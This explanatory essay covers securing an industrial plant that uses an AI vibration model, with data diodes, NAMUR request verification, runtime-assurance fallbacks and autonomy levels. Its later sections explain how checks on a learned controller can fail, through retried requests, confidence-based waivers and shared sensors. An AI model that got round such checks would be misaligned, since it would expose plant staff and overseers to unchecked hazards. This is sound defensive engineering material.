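At a minimum, NCSC expects fixed lists of which devices may communicate across a boundary. A more capable filter examines the commands inside each message, so it can let the historian read the vibration of pump A but block any attempt to write a value to the controller. To examine encrypted messages, the filter must be able to decrypt them, and that ability makes it an attractive target for attackers.

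A buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), lies between the plant and everything outside it. The plant copies its historian to a second historian in the buffer, and office systems query the copy. If the copying runs in one direction only, deleting or resetting the copy does not affect the original.

NCSC also wants every connection to start inside the plant, so that no port is open to outsiders. The joint guidance of December 2025 on AI in operational technology likewise advises plants to push data outward. However, data can still come back in over a connection that starts inside. When a data historian opens an ordinary network connection to a supplier's cloud server, an attacker who controls the server can put harmful data in its reply.

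A data diode enforces one-way data flow in hardware. In a common design, the plant side has a light source and the outer side has only a light detector, so no data can travel back, whatever the software settings. In the setup that OT Security Notes (2026) describes, a sending device reads the plant's historian and transmits the values across the diode, a receiving device writes them to a replica, and office applications read only the replica.

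### Pump data in the NAMUR Open Architecture

The process industries have a standard design for getting maintenance data out of a plant, called the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA). NAMUR, an association of companies that use process automation, presented it in November 2016. Modern sensors produce a great deal of information about the condition of equipment, but plants could previously use it only at very high cost. *MTP and NOA* (2021), published by NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI, calls this problem "stranded data".

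Suppose the accelerometer on pump A reads 4 millimetres per second. In the core process control area, the pump controller compares the reading with its alarm limit of 7, as it did before the plant had a model. NAMUR's recommendation NE 175 leaves this area unchanged and adds a second, read-only channel beside it, which collects the vibration value and information about the sensor's health. Most such channels use HART, a digital signal that many field devices already send over their wiring.

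The data then reach a security gateway, the subject of NE 177. Process Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation* lists the three security zones that NE 177 defines: core process control, monitoring and optimisation on the site, and monitoring and optimisation elsewhere. The gateway retrieves data from the core and makes them available on the other side, in one direction and without any feedback. NE 177 also has two protection profiles, Basic and Extended, which follow IEC 62443-3-3 and give different levels of security. Their requirements apply to both the gateway and the automation system, so a plant cannot meet a profile just by buying a gateway.

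In the on-site monitoring area, an aggregating server combines the pump data with data from other equipment, and the vibration model analyzes the combined data. If the supplier runs the model in its own cloud, the data cross another boundary into the off-site zone. The model's notice about the bearing goes to the planning software. Any change to the core based on the model's output has to take a separate return path with its own checks, which NE 178 covers.

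NOA also allows extra sensors that send data directly to the monitoring area. This would help with a weakness in the pumps' safety case, where the fixed alarm and the model both depend on one accelerometer. If the model had its own wireless accelerometer, one loose sensor could no longer give both bad data. The plant would have to secure the radio link, since wireless signals can travel beyond the site.

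The second channel could affect the availability or security of the existing system, although NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI say it cannot do so under any circumstances. Collecting data from a HART device usually involves sending it a request, and old equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns that the active scanning common on office networks may knock an older device offline. The part of the gateway that collects data is therefore on the core side of the boundary and needs as much care as a controller.

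The four associations report that Bayer was using NOA to collect health data from more than 4,000 analytical measuring points, which could save a six-figure sum in euros. This is evidence that the channel is useful, but it comes from the design's promoters and does not measure safety. The associations also warn that some products at a 2018 trade show carried a "NOA-inside" sticker without proof of compliance. A buyer should ask the supplier to demonstrate that nothing sent from the monitoring side of the gateway reaches the core.

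### How a software update stopped a nuclear unit

On 7 March 2008, a two-way link between the business network and a control system allowed a software update to trigger the shutdown of Unit 2 at the Hatch nuclear plant. Krebs reported that the updated business computer reset the control system's data when it restarted, and the safety systems wrongly treated the missing data as a fall in the cooling water.

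The official record confirms the shutdown but shows that the water level really did fall. According to the *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the unit was at full power at 14:46 when it lost its feedwater, which replaces the water the reactor boils into steam. The reactor shut down automatically when the level reached 3 inches above the gauge's zero mark. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below zero. Two emergency systems, which had started at 35 inches below zero, restored the level.

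The top of the fuel was about 150 inches below zero, so at least 90 inches (2.3 metres) of water still covered it. One emergency system delivered an unsteady flow until operators took manual control, and everything else worked as required.

The plant reported the event to the NRC on the day it happened, while the cause of the lost feedwater was still under investigation. The link to the software update comes from Krebs's report. The two accounts are consistent if the reset data made the control system cut off the feedwater.

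A data diode between the control system and the business network would have stopped the reset, because the computer could have received data but not sent any back. A one-way copy in a buffer network would also have stopped it, because the restart would have reset only the copy. A filter that blocked write commands might have worked too. An ordinary firewall probably would not have worked, because the two computers were supposed to exchange data and the engineer was doing authorised work.

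For pumps A and B, the equivalent would be the model's computer restarting and writing zeros into the pump controllers, which would stop both pumps. The trip would then have to shut off the feed.

### One-way rules in nuclear plants

The year after Hatch, the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 5.71 on cyber security. Its levels run in the opposite order to the Purdue model's, so level 4 is the most protected and contains the safety and security systems. Data may flow only one way, from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2. A computer at a less protected level may not open communication with one at a more protected level.

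NOA has one main boundary around all of core process control and provides for requests to come back through a separate check. The nuclear guide has two one-way boundaries and no route back through either. A chemical plant could add the second boundary by placing the trip behind its own diode, inside the area that holds the pump controllers. An intruder who reached the controllers would then have no network route to the trip.

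The location of the outer boundary matters as much as its strength. According to the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft revision of the guide, the commission decided in October 2010 that its cyber-security rule also covers equipment outside the reactor systems if that equipment affects radiological safety. Feedwater equipment is usually outside the reactor systems. At Hatch, a one-way boundary around the emergency systems alone would have left the feedwater exposed. Similarly, a diode around the trip would not stop a bad message from switching off the cooling pumps.

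Operators may follow the guide or use other methods that satisfy the regulation behind it. The NRC issued the finished revision in February 2023. In June 2026 it published for comment *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5103* (2026), which would revise a newer guide, 5.96.

### Planning for a barrier to fail

Zero trust is an approach to security in which no user or device gains access merely by being on the right network. The system checks each request, and defenders plan as if an intruder were already inside. A pump controller, for example, would not obey a stop command simply because it came from inside the plant.

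CISA and four other US government bodies published guidance on zero trust for operational technology in April 2026. It describes segmentation as one of the most effective controls but warns that it is not foolproof. People connect networks meant to stay apart, misconfigure virtual networks and write access rules that are too generous. The guidance therefore advises against buying equipment that is secure only if nothing else can reach it. It also recommends separating control systems from safety systems and setting read and write permissions for individual values inside a controller. For example, a plant could let its data historian read the speed of pump A but not change it.

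Much of this is hard to apply to old equipment. According to CISA, most operational networks use no encryption or authentication, and applying office security methods wholesale is neither reasonable nor feasible. Plants also need emergency access, because a check that locks out an operator during an emergency could lead to the accident it was meant to prevent. CISA generally considers digital signatures safer than full encryption, because an expired certificate need not halt communication if the messages remain readable.

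In its guidance, NCSC asks owners to write a business case for each connection, including whether a failure in a business system could shut down a physical process. An accurate answer to that question at Hatch would have revealed the danger. NCSC also states that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over equipment. A model that can stop a pump goes against that advice, however accurate it is. NCSC's principles are goals, not minimum requirements, so a plant can depart from them, but it should record its reasons.

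Both documents tell plants to prepare for disconnection. If the supplier of the vibration model is hacked, a plant with a separate, well-controlled link for each supplier can cut that supplier's link and keep the others, while a plant with a flat network, where every device can reach every other, may have to cut every external connection. A data diode lets the plant keep sending pump data out while it blocks everything else. CISA suggests that a plant might shut down operations if it finds an intruder on its safety network, since losing money is better than running a dangerous process without reliable protection.

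Disconnection may also leave the plant without its model for weeks, which is manageable if technicians still do their weekly listening rounds. If the plant has dropped those rounds, it would lose its only regular check on the bearings just when an intruder might be tampering with the pumps.

### Putting the worst outcome out of digital reach

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory argues that critical equipment should not depend entirely on defenders staying ahead of attackers. Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, points to an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Firewalls, gateways and historians all run on software, so faster discovery of flaws weakens many of the barriers in the table at once, but it does not affect the spring in a relief valve.

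The laboratory's method, Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, starts with the functions that must not fail. Engineers work out how the plant delivers each one, then redesign it so that no digital attack can cause the worst failure. Steffenson stresses that the aim is to limit the consequences rather than disconnect everything.

At the reactor, the outcome to exclude is a burst vessel. Engineers could fit a plate with a small fixed hole in the feed pipe, so that the chemicals can never enter faster than the relief system can handle. They could also wire the trip with simple relays instead of a programmable computer. Suppose a relief valve of the right size fails once in 100 demands, and an intruder has disabled both the trip and the operator's alarm. If cooling still fails once in ten years:

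burst vessels per year = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000 years.

Without the valve, the figure would be one in ten years. If the intruder also stops the pumps, the valve still prevents a burst in 99 of 100 attacks. The valve releases hot chemicals, so the plant needs somewhere safe to collect them.

Steffenson also argues that redesign is becoming better value as software, analysts and monitoring get more expensive. This is plausible for a new reactor, where a fixed plate in a pipe costs little, but fitting a larger relief system to an old vessel can require a long shutdown. Steffenson gives no figures, and the laboratory has promoted this approach for more than a decade, so independent cost studies would be better evidence.

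### Faults that a one-way link does not stop

Network barriers cannot stop a wrong work order, because people carry it out. Even if a diode perfectly blocks the electronic route back into the plant, the model can mistake a healthy pump bearing for a worn one, and a technician then goes to work on the pump. An operator can also type a setting that the model recommends into the control system. A diode alone therefore cannot put a pump scheduler at usage level D. The plant still needs its rule that nobody opens one pump until the other has started and run properly.

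A shared sensor can mislead the model and the trip together, even if data flow only outwards. Suppose the plant replaces the operator's high-temperature alarm with a warning from the model, and an operator still fails to act on it one time in ten. With separate sensors, the estimate remains one runaway in 20,000 years. Now suppose the model gets its temperature from the trip's own sensor, and that sensor accounts for 0.002 of the trip's 0.005 chance of failing on demand. Whenever the sensor fails, the warning fails too:

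runaways per year = 0.1 × (0.002 + 0.003 × 0.1) = 0.00023, or one in about 4,300 years.

The estimated risk is more than four times as high, even though the diode worked perfectly. Sending a copy of the trip's reading outwards is still useful, because staff can compare it with another sensor's and notice when the two disagree.

An attacker who compromises a supplier can get past a one-way link because the plant still has to accept the supplier's deliveries. CISA notes that attackers have already broken into networks through updates to trusted vendors' software. Suppose an attacker alters an update for the pump controllers before the supplier signs it. A technician at the plant finds the signature valid and installs the update from a memory stick, because the signature shows who issued the software but not whether it was altered before signing. If the same supplier made the trip system that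 protects the plant when the pumps fail, one bad update could disable both. Buying the two systems from different suppliers, or at least updating them months apart, reduces that risk.

Purchased equipment may also contain connections that the plant doesn't know about. For example, a vibration monitor could contain a cellular modem that lets the supplier read it remotely. A diode at the edge of the plant network can't block the modem's traffic, because that traffic doesn't pass through it. NCSC advises buyers to identify every technology in a product, because hidden devices can change how it connects.

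Temporary connections are another weakness. A supplier might need remote access for four hours a month to tune the sensors. If someone leaves the connection open all year, it is available to an intruder for about 180 times as long as the supplier needs it. NCSC tells owners who find a device exposed to the internet to ask whether its designers meant the exposure to be temporary and how long it has lasted. It recommends opening such connections only when needed and closing them afterwards.

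Setting access to expire automatically is more dependable than writing an end date in a logbook. Official access also has to be quick to get, because staff who wait days for it may set up their own, a risk that CISA raises. A technician's laptop needs the same controls as a permanent connection. In the United States, the NRC treats digital test and maintenance equipment for safety systems as covered by its cyber-security rule.

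### Delay, lost functions and harder updates

On an ordinary network connection, the receiver confirms each piece of data, and the sender repeats anything that went missing. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, points out that a data diode removes this back channel, which reliable delivery depends on. Engineers can instead have the sender transmit everything twice. If one message in 1,000 goes missing at random, the chance of losing both copies is about one in a million, but a broken cable still loses everything. Each message therefore needs a number and a time so that the receiving side can raise an alarm when data stop arriving.

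Copying data through a gateway and a second historian also adds a delay, which may be seconds or minutes depending on the design. Bearings usually wear over weeks, so the delay hardly affects a maintenance model. Protection that has to act within seconds should stay in the pump's own controller, where it doesn't depend on the link.

The diode's larger drawback is that it blocks the model's requests for more detail. When the vibration of pump A rises, an analyst may want a detailed recording to see whether the inner or outer ring of the bearing is damaged. The model could request one over a two-way link, but with a diode the sensor has to send detailed recordings whether or not anyone needs them. At 10,000 measurements a second and two bytes each, continuous recording would produce about 1.7 gigabytes a day for each sensor. A ten-second recording every hour would produce about 5 megabytes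 a day, which is enough to follow slow wear but could miss a brief fault between recordings.

Software inside the boundary becomes harder to update because staff can't send corrections over the network. They have to bring them in on removable media, which CISA identifies as a significant route for attackers into isolated systems. They must then wait for a maintenance shutdown to install them, and a separate system for testing them first may be too expensive. The gateway's own software needs frequent updates because it is exposed to outside networks. NCSC therefore recommends boundary equipment that staff can update or replace without stopping the process.

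These drawbacks are a reason to run the vibration model outside the core, where engineers can retrain, restart or replace it without touching a controller. A small model inside the pump controller would respond faster and not depend on the link, but engineers would have to bring every new version in across the boundary.

Operators who want the lost functions back may want to install a second diode pointing inwards. NCSC calls this an anti-pattern if software on the plant side has to interpret the incoming data, because a malicious message could exploit a flaw in that software. The two diodes would then amount to an expensive two-way link. For data that must travel inwards, NCSC prefers a design in which hardware checks the structure of each message before any plant software reads it. A correctly formed message can still carry a dangerous command, such as stopping pump A while pump B is dismantled.

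## How can a model's requests be checked before equipment obeys them?

If a plant lets its vibration model send change requests, the plant has to check how each request would affect the equipment. NAMUR's recommendation NE 178, published in 2025, describes how to do this for the return path into the plant in the NAMUR Open Architecture, using a method called "verification of request".

Checking requests one at a time suits a model that requests changes only occasionally. A model that adjusts equipment every few seconds needs runtime assurance, which is continuous supervision with a conventional controller ready to take over.

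### Who asks, who checks and who acts

NE 178 divides the handling of a request among three components. *Modelling of the NAMUR NE 178 “Verification of Request” concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2025) represents them in software. The request issuer is the program that requests a change, here the vibration model. A verification server checks the issuer's identity and whether the request is valid. An automation server, which has access to the controllers, compares the request with the plant's state and carries it out.

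*An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System* (Zhao, Schoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps. The system establishes who sent the request and what that sender may change, then checks that the request is complete. It translates the request into the plant's own settings and holds it in a queue. When the request's turn comes, the system checks that the equipment is ready and compares the new values with their limits. If a request fails any step, the system stops processing it, and it must carry out each request in full or not at all. NE 178 sets the order of the steps but lets each plant write its own rules.

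The checks should run on the control side. If the checker ran beside the model, an intruder who took over the model's computer could also change the limits. The checker would also have to rely on the copy of the plant's data sent out from the control side, which may be minutes old. Zhao and colleagues criticise an earlier design that ran the checks in a commercial cloud, because this exposed the checks to attack and made the plant depend on an outside service.

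Translating requests inside the plant also keeps its internal layout private. The model can send a request to change "pump A" without having the controller address that starts the motor. According to Valve World Expo, NE 178 is meant to protect such details, and feedback to the sender should not reveal internal information either.

Checking requests does not help if the model can reach the pumps by another route, or if something in a request can relax the check. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that waives the check when the model reports high confidence. A faulty model can also report high confidence, so the rule could let even its worst requests through.

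### One request to the pumps

Suppose the vibration of pump A has risen to 4 millimetres per second. To take some load off the bearing, the model sends the request "slow pump A to 60% of full speed and start pump B". The table gives rules the plant might apply.

| Check | Rule at the reactor | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The sender has a valid certificate | A laptop posing as the model |
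| Permitted action | The model may ask for this change once a day and may never ask for a change to the trip | A request to raise the trip temperature |
| Range | A running pump stays between 50% and 100% of full speed | Slowing pump A to 10% |
| Rate of change | Speed changes by at most 5 percentage points a minute | A drop from 100% to 60% in one step |
| Plant state | Both pumps are available and the reactor is at its normal temperature | Slowing pump A while pump B is in the workshop |
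| Conflict | No other change to the cooling or the feed is in progress | Slowing pump A while another program raises the feed |
| Expiry | The request is less than two minutes old | A request left in the queue overnight |
| Confirmation | A flow meter shows that pump B is delivering water before pump A slows | Slowing pump A when pump B is running against a closed valve |

The model listed "slow pump A" as the first step, but it has to come second. The controller starts pump B, waits for the flow meter to confirm the flow, and then slows pump A over eight minutes. If the flow from pump B drops during that time, the controller returns pump A to full speed.

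The rule against carrying out part of a request does not cover this case. The system can approve both halves and send both commands, and pump B may still fail to start. Confirmation therefore has to come from the flow meter, because a record of the controller's command doesn't show that water is moving.

The plant's state can also change while a request waits. Pump B might be available when the request arrives and isolated for repair ten minutes later. In NE 178, the check on the equipment comes after the queue, so the check can use current readings.

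### A water tank and a stirrer

Pakala and Diedrich tried the method on a water tank with an inlet valve, an outlet valve and a level sensor. A local controller kept the level between a minimum and a maximum. Outside software could read the data but not change anything, and it could make only two requests, to open the inlet valve or to close it.

In the demonstration, the outside software sends the plant a request to close the inlet. The verification server confirms that the sender is allowed to make this request and converts the request into a named valve and a new position. The automation server then reads the water level. If the level is below the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum, the server rejects the request so that the tank keeps a reserve if the supply never comes back. Otherwise, it closes both valves and reports success. Each party stores every message.

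That report of success is weak evidence that the valves moved. Pakala and Diedrich assume that a valve always moves correctly when its setting is changed in the software, but a real valve can jam. The outside software would then show the inlet as closed while the tank kept filling. Checking the water level again a few minutes later would reveal the fault.

Zhao and colleagues put all six steps on one industrial computer and connected it to a laboratory plant made of exchangeable units. In one of eight tests, the system carried out a valid request to set a stirrer to 700 revolutions per minute. The other tests included an unknown user, a user without permission, a request with no description, a missing member of staff and a value outside its limits. The system stopped the request in each of these cases and recorded the reason.

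Testing each rule once shows that it can work, but not how often the system would make mistakes. Operators started the requests by hand, so the tests did not show how the system would handle many requests from a learned model. Zhao and colleagues state that industry has not yet fully implemented NE 178.

Their sample rules also lack two checks that a plant could easily leave out. The stirrer's speed has an upper limit of 2,000 revolutions per minute but no lower limit. A similar rule for a cooling pump would allow a request for zero speed, its most dangerous setting. None of the rules checks a request's age. The sample request is timestamped 19:00, and the system received it more than 13 minutes later. Such a delay hardly matters for a laboratory stirrer, and someone may have typed the time by hand. But the queue is designed to survive a power cut, so at the reactor an old request to slow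 pump A could take effect after a restart.

Rejection messages can also reveal too much. The design sends them to whoever made the request, and one stated that key personnel were not present. An intruder could learn from it that nobody was watching the equipment. A plant could log the full reason internally and reply only "not accepted". Plants can edit all these rules, and the gaps are in the examples, not in NE 178 itself.

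### When a trusted controller takes over

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce runtime assurance. The system only had to detect the last moment at which a simple manoeuvre would still work, without determining why the pilot was flying badly.

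The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to software. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the equipment. A monitor watches the equipment, and a simple, trusted controller stands by as the fallback. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call the set of conditions from which the fallback can guarantee recovery the recoverable region. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula, which in words is:

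command sent = the untrusted controller's command, if the predicted next state is in the recoverable region; otherwise the fallback's command.

The recoverable region excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback while the fallback still has enough time to work.

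Suppose the plant installs a learned controller that varies the speed of the cooling pumps to save electricity. The fallback runs both pumps at full speed and needs 60 seconds to stop the temperature rising. The trip acts at 120°C. In the worst case the reactor warms by 0.1°C per second, the monitor checks every 10 seconds, and its sensor may read 1°C too low. The plant subtracts the rise during the fallback's 60 seconds, the rise between two checks and the sensor error:

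switching temperature = 120 − (0.1 × 60) − (0.1 × 10) − 1 = 112°C.

Each part is necessary. If the sensor reads just under 112°C when the reactor is at 113°C, the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge. Ten seconds later the reactor is at 114°C and the fallback takes over. The temperature stops rising after another minute, just below 120°C.

The plant also has to decide when to return control to the learned controller. If the monitor did so as soon as the reading fell below 112°C, the two controllers could alternate every few seconds and wear out the pumps. Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched design, in which the fallback controller stays in control until a separate condition is met. At the reactor, that condition might be that the reading has stayed below 108°C for ten minutes and an operator has agreed to the switch.

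A fallback does not make a bad controller acceptable. The safety case for the pumps allows 0.12 demands on the trip a year, and ordinary pump failures already cause 0.1, which leaves 0.02 for the learned controller. If the fallback fails one time in ten, the controller must not drive the reactor to 112°C more than 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. The limit is lower if the maintenance model's false alarms use up any of the 0.02. Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

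The design goes back to the 1990s, but researchers still build on it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) use it as the last layer of protection in vehicles and robots that contain large general-purpose models. They argue that a model's good benchmark results do not show that the whole machine will fail safely. In their design, these models help with perception and planning but do not control the machine directly.

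### Supervision methods in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Clause 10 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints in full, favors designing a system to tolerate a model's failure over only improving the model. It describes three arrangements that a plant can use separately or together: a fallback without AI, a supervisor that restricts what the model can do, and several models whose answers the system compares or combines.

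A monitor can trigger a fallback when the model's inputs show conditions that were missing from its training data. Separate limits on each sensor can miss some of these conditions. For example, a vibration of 4 millimetres per second and a half-speed flow might each be common in the training data but never occur together, so nobody would have tested how the model responds to the pair. A monitor can also watch the model's outputs and switch to the fallback when they cross a boundary, which can be fixed or change with the state of the plant. It can also use the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, but according to the technical report, classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

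The monitor can be a learned model, for example a small network trained on the outputs of the large one. A learned monitor is harder to justify than a fixed temperature limit because the plant's operator has to show that the two models are independent enough, which is difficult when one learned from the other.

A supervisor that restricts the model is sometimes called a safety cage. For the pumps, it might keep the speed between 50% and 100% whatever the learned controller outputs. If the engineers narrow the range to between 95% and 100%, the controller can do little harm, but it also can't save much electricity. The technical report notes that under tight limits, the model behaves like the limiter.

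Fixed limits on commands also work badly for equipment that responds slowly. A pump speed of 60% may be safe at 100°C and dangerous at 115°C, because the reactor keeps heating for a while after the pump speeds up. Control engineers can handle this with a barrier function, a mathematical method that defines a region the equipment will not leave as long as its commands meet certain conditions. The region is usually smaller than safety requires, and the method does not steer the equipment back towards the middle of it. The technical report therefore suggests using the barrier as a signal to switch to a conventional controller, as in Simplex.

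Using several models works only if they make different mistakes. The technical report recommends different teams, training data, hardware and sensors. Three networks that vote on the condition of pump A will all be wrong if they share a loose accelerometer.

Clause 10 also covers statistical tests of a model's error rate. Dangerous events are rare, so the technical report suggests including more of them in the tests than would occur naturally. For the learned pump controller, that would mean many tests of a failed pump or a sudden rise in heat, and fewer of normal operation.

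### A cement mill with conventional safeguards

*Validate and Enable Machine Learning in Industrial AI* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned controller that the American company Petuum installed at two large cement works. One of its tasks was to set the feed rate of a vertical mill, which grinds material for cement. Strong vibration in the mill is a danger sign and can have many causes, including failed grout and distorted steel. The model had too little data on these causes to predict them all.

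Petuum therefore kept conventional rules alongside the model. When vibration rose above 0.45, the system entered what the company called survival mode, in which the rules took over. They held the feed rate near the allowed minimum because the plant's staff knew that a low feed rate reduced the mill's vibration. The rules also took over when incoming data fell outside set bounds.

The arrangement resembles Simplex, but its rule has less margin. Its threshold depends on the current vibration, whereas the reactor's 112°C limit is calculated from how long the fallback needs. The conventional rules were part of the same Petuum product as the model, so a crash or a lost data connection could disable both at once. The plant's own controllers would therefore still need limits.

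A safeguard should read the sensor directly, because data cleaning can remove real readings. Petuum's account of its data cleaning describes a rule that engineers had set for removing faulty readings from one signal, using data from June, when the values never exceeded 70. In August the signal reached the 80s, and the rule deleted these genuine readings as errors. The engineers caught this before the system went into service, but a safeguard that used the cleaned signal could have missed a real surge. The safeguard should also check the age of each reading, because by default Petuum's software filled gaps with the last value.

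### When the limits are wrong

The 112°C limit depends on the numbers used to calculate it. If the reactor can warm by 0.2°C per second, the same calculation gives a limit of 105°C. If the limit stayed at 112°C, the temperature could rise towards 127°C, and the trip would have to act. Heat also speeds up the reaction, so the warming rate near 120°C may be higher than any rate engineers measured at 100°C. The calculation also leaves out error in the trip's own sensor. If that sensor can read 1°C too high, the trip may act at 119°C, and avoiding an unnecessary shutdown takes another degree of margin.

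Assuming the worst about everything can also set the limit too low. If the reactor normally runs at 108°C, a limit of 105°C would leave the fallback permanently in charge and make the learned controller useless. Managers would then have a reason to prefer the more optimistic figure. It is better for engineers to time the fallback on the real pumps before the learned controller goes into service, and to repeat the test after any change to the pumps or the recipe.

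The monitor can also check for signs that the assumptions have failed. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second trigger to the usual boundary, based on how uncertain the system's behaviour has become, so that physical faults as well as software faults can cause a switch to the fallback. At the reactor, the fallback could take over whenever the temperature rises clearly faster than 0.1°C per second, even at 100°C.

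The right limit may change from day to day. If pump B is away for repair and the fallback, with only pump A, needs 120 seconds instead of 60, the switching temperature falls to 106°C (120 − 12 − 1 − 1). *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a method for mobile robots that works out the recoverable region during operation and chooses among several fallbacks. The robots stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults. A plant could get much of the benefit from a simple table with one limit for two available pumps and another for one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use, so a supplier's standard limit is not enough.

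### Safe requests that add up to an unsafe state

Two requests that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a reaction gives off 100 units of heat and the cooling pump can remove 130. One program sends a request to slow the pump by 15%, which would leave 110.5 units of cooling. Another sends a request to raise the feed by 15%, which would increase the heat to 115. If the checker compares each request with the original state, both pass, but together they make the reactor produce more heat than the pump can remove.

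The engineering solution is to send all requests that affect cooling or heat through one checker, which finishes each request before considering the next. The checker should judge the state each request would leave the plant in, not the size of the change. It would then reject the second request, because 115 units of heat would exceed 110.5 units of cooling. The same rule catches a series of small changes. Four consecutive requests, each to slow a pump by 20% of its current speed, would take it from full speed to about 41%, so a lower limit of 50% would block the fourth.

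Retries cause a different problem when the checker relies on a statistical test. Wan and colleagues consider a checker that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe requests. A model that receives a refusal can change its request slightly and try again. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe request gets through in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a checker wrongly approves 5% of unsafe requests and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. This can happen without malice, because many planning programs routinely try again after a refusal. The chance rises less if the checker tends to make the same mistake each time, but operators can seldom be sure that it does.

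Wan and colleagues recommend a checker that works out all the safe actions from the state of the plant before it considers any request. If the checker uses fixed rules, repeated requests do not add risk. They prove that the chance of breaking a safety limit is then at most Γ + η, where Γ is the chance that the true state of the plant is ever outside the range the checker considers possible, and η is the chance that the engineers' original analysis was wrong. Neither term depends on the model, so developers can retrain it without repeating this part of the safety case. The proof covers a single checker that no request can bypass, so separate checkers for the pumps and the feed would need a new analysis.

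### A sensor that misleads the checker

A checker on the control side may still use the same sensor as the model. If the reactor's temperature sensor sticks at 105°C while the real temperature climbs to 118°C, the model requests a slower speed for pump A and the checker approves it, because both read 105°C.

Better software cannot solve this. Wan and colleagues prove that for any checker:

a + b + d ≥ 1

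where a is the chance of approving an action when it is unsafe, b is the chance of refusing it when it is safe, and d measures how well the available readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With the stuck sensor, d is 0. A checker that approves the request 99% of the time when the reactor really is at 105°C must also approve it at least 99% of the time at 118°C. If a second sensor raises d to 0.95, the two error rates could in principle add up to as little as 0.05.

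The second measurement should work differently from the first. The plant could use the cooling water's flow and temperature rise to calculate how much heat the water carries away, then compare the result with the reading from the reactor's own sensor. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking that readings are plausible and that every component is still sending signals. A reading that does not change at all for ten minutes is suspicious in a working reactor.

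When the readings disagree, the checker can approve only actions that are safe whichever reading is right. Starting pump B is safe at both 105°C and 118°C, but slowing pump A is safe only at the lower temperature. The checker would therefore approve only the first half of the model's request. NE 178 does not allow a system to carry out half a request, so the model would have to request the start of pump B separately. If no requested action is safe at both temperatures, the fallback takes over.

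### When stopping is dangerous

The simplest fallback in ISO/IEC TR 5469 is to switch the power off. That works for a machine that is safe at rest, but stopping the reactor's pumps would cause the accident that the fallback is meant to prevent. Similarly, an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft that fly in a safe circle instead. The reactor's engineers also need a safe condition that the plant can hold for hours.

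Running both pumps at full speed may not be a sufficient fallback, because in some processes too much cooling slows the reaction while the feed continues. Unreacted chemicals then build up and can later react all at once. In those processes, the fallback must also reduce the feed, though this is still not enough for a batch reactor that already holds its full charge.

The plant must also keep the fallback available. If the fallback depends on pump B and a backup power supply, the learned controller may run only while both are ready. Before a technician isolates pump B, an operator should return the pumps to conventional control, unless engineers have shown that pump A alone is enough. In some processes, the fallback may be unable to reach a safe condition in time from normal operation. No switching temperature would be low enough in such a plant, so the model should only give advice.

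Engineers also have to choose what happens when the monitor fails. The F-16's system will not start a recovery if one of its supporting systems has failed, because wrong position data could make it fly the aircraft into the ground, and a conscious pilot can still fly. At the reactor, leaving the untrusted controller in charge without a monitor would be more dangerous than starting the fallback. The fallback should therefore start when the monitor's signal is lost, and the switch that starts it should work without any software from the model's supplier.

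## How much autonomy do plants give AI, and with what results?

A plant can give a model some control over equipment if the model's requests are checked and there is a conventional fallback. The usage levels from A1 to D are little help in deciding how much autonomy the model should have. The table below lists six steps of autonomy, from least to most.

| Limit | What the pump model could do | Real example |
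|---|---|---|
| Read only | Show a vibration score on a dashboard | AI that flags unusual traffic on plant networks |
| Advise | Suggest that a planner have pump A inspected | Google's first AI for data-centre cooling, from 2016 |
| Open a work order | Put the inspection into the planning system | Nearest example: maintenance agents that do routine planning tasks |
| Send a checked request | Ask to slow pump A, which the control system may refuse | Laboratory trials of NE 178 |
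| Act within fixed bounds | Vary the pump speed between 50% and 100% | Google's later cooling system; a distillation column in Japan |
| Act freely | Set any speed and stop either pump | None of these deployments |

More autonomy does not always make an AI more dangerous. A controller that varies office fan speeds within fixed bounds can hardly hurt anyone, while a work order from an AI can lead a technician to open a reactor's only working pump.

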